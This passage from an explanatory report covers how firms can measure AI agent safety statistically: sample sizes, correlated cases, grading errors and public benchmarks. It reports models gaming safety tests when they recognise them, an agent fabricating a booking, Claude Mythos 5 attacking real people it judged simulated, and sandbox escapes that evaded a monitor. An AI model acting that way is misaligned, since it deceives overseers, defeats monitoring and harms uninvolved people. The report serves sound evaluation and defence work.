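where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe. For rates of 1% and 3%, n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 765.

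| What the firm wants to establish | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 2% | About 150, with no failures |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299, with no failures |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995, with no failures |
| A difference between 6% and 1% | About 210 per model |
| A difference between 3% and 1% | About 765 per model |
| A difference between 1% and 0.5% | About 4,670 per model |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for 299, 2,995 and 4,670 cases. Kaur argues that safety tests of ordinary size are informative about common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones.

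The retailer's three invented candidates, models A, B and C, took unsafe actions in 0.5%, 1% and 6% of tasks. Distinguishing C from B would take about 210 cases per model, which is realistic for a company that has already labelled 300 emails. Distinguishing B from A would take 4,670 per model, so the retailer could use an in-house test to avoid C but probably not to choose between A and B. That choice can matter, because A was worth its higher price if an unsafe action cost $20.

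Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake because B would fail at least one of 150 cases about 78% of the time, even though its true failure rate of 1% is half the retailer's 2% ceiling.

Company evals usually have closer to 150 cases than 3,000. Microsoft suggests at least 100 prompts for checking its router, and Doubleword's example has 150. Some public safety sets aren't much bigger. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found that results on two public sets, of 250 and 313 prompts, weren't enough on their own to support a claim that one model was better than others at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A large firm can build a much bigger set, as Thomson Reuters did with 11,167 adversarial prompts.

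### Copies, repeats and harder attacks

A test set can contain less information than its size suggests. If the retailer writes 15 attacks and pastes each into ten emails, it has 150 cases, but a model that resists an attack in one email will probably resist it in the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 150 cases give as much information as about 79 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 2% to about 3.8%. The correction is approximate, but similarity between cases always weakens a clean result.

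Running the same case several times also helps because models don't always give the same answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single run disagreed with the majority verdict for about 7.5% of them. It recommends at least three runs, though even three can miss a weakness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small minority of prompts caused most failures. An attacker who finds one of those prompts will keep using it. When CAISI tried each of its five kinds of attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

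Better attacks can provide far more evidence than extra test cases. In an illustration by Kaur, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If a tester instead used ordinary prompts, and an unsafe model failed on one in 1,000 and a safe model on one in 2,000, the tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure for equally strong evidence. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because the attacker adapts each message to the last reply.

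The retailer can check whether its attacks are strong enough by running them on a model it knows is easy to hijack. If that model resists them too, the attacks are too weak, and a good score for the new model is very little evidence that it is hard to hijack.

### Problems that more cases won't solve

The judge model that grades the tests may be wrong. In Baek and colleagues' human checks, it agreed with people on 99.3% of the Singapore institute's criteria and 95.6% of the Korean institute's. That is accurate enough for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 cases on a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the judge wrongly flags 0.7% of the safe ones. The judge will report about 21 false failures alongside the three real ones. Staff can read the flagged cases in an afternoon, but they would have to read the rest to find any failures the judge missed.

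Judges can be too lenient or too harsh. One agent in the study read only the titles of some reports, and the judge praised it for protecting sensitive text the agent had never opened. In the Korean fine-tuning experiment, the judge exaggerated the harm. Ordinary code is a better grader for anything it can check, such as whether an email went to an unapproved address.

Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date. CAISI and UK AISI developed their new attacks against an older Claude model in an office setting, but the attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings. A stranger may be able to hijack the retailer's agent without knowing much about it. A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for attacks like those in the set, so the retailer needs to add new ones regularly. Each time it does, it should also rerun the set on its current model so that the scores it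 compares come from the same test.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) went from almost never recognising a well-known alignment test to recognising it nearly as often as American models.

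An email about a broken chair is much less likely to make a model suspect it is being tested than the dramatic fictional scenarios in many alignment tests. Baek and colleagues saw agents openly recognise the simulation in only one of 12 scenarios, which involved booking flights on an imitation website. When the site wouldn't open, one agent decided it was in a demo and made up a reservation. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by using real old emails and realistic order records, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

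When a model suspects it is being tested, a firm should discount its good behaviour more than its bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

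Testing is weakest against a hidden backdoor. If the secret phrase that triggers it is eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and 3,000 test cases have practically no chance of including the right one. The retailer can avoid developers it distrusts and limit what a compromised model can do.

### Permissions, approval and filters

Limited permissions work even if nobody recognises the attack. If the retailer's software lets the agent reply only to the person who wrote in, and open only that person's orders, the agent can't forward ten strangers' messages to an attacker. Yu's gate, which applied rules like these, stopped the attacks but lowered task completion by about three percentage points. The firm pays for the engineering and loses the work the agent can no longer do. Attackers can still misuse whatever the rules allow, so a $50 limit on each refund should come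 with a limit on the daily total.

Human approval takes more paid staff time as volume grows, and it makes some customers wait longer. If the agent answers 3,000 emails a day and a person spends 20 seconds checking each reply, the checks take almost 17 hours a day. If only refunds above $20 need approval, and one email in 50 leads to such a refund, the checks take 20 minutes a day.

Ordinary software should determine which actions need approval, because a model that is wrong about what it is allowed to do may also be wrong about when it needs approval. If the action is sending an email, the reviewer should see the actual email and recipient, not the agent's summary, which may be false. Good figures on how many bad actions reviewers catch are hard to find, and a tired reviewer may approve nearly everything.

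A firm that leaves a closed supplier has to pay for its own filters or choose a host that includes them. It can filter incoming emails, or have a second model monitor the agent's actions and stop suspicious ones. UK AISI tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. 许 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and the model's usual safeguards were off.

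The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring probably works better alongside tight permissions, which leave an agent fewer simple ways to do harm. A cheap model may be worse than Mythos 5.2 at evading a monitor, but a hijacked email agent may need to send only one ordinary-looking message to cause damage.

### Sharing the cost of large tests

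If each case takes five minutes to write, a set of 3,000 takes 250 hours. Fifty firms doing this separately would spend 12,500 hours, much of it on the same attacks. It makes more sense for governments, nonprofits and developers to pay for large tests and publish the results, as many already do. After the public hijacking competition, CAISI said that comparing models this way can help users judge the risks of adopting them.

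Published results are useful only if they include enough detail. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't even establish that there were no failures if the report gives neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. The Singaporean and Korean institutes ran the same scenarios in harnesses they had built separately. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, the best model's work was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's harness and 35.0% in Korea's. But the same model had the highest share of fully safe runs in both harnesses, on both institutes' scenarios. The retailer could reasonably use public rankings to rule out the worst candidates, then test the others on a few hundred of its own cases, with the prompts, tools and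 host it plans to use.
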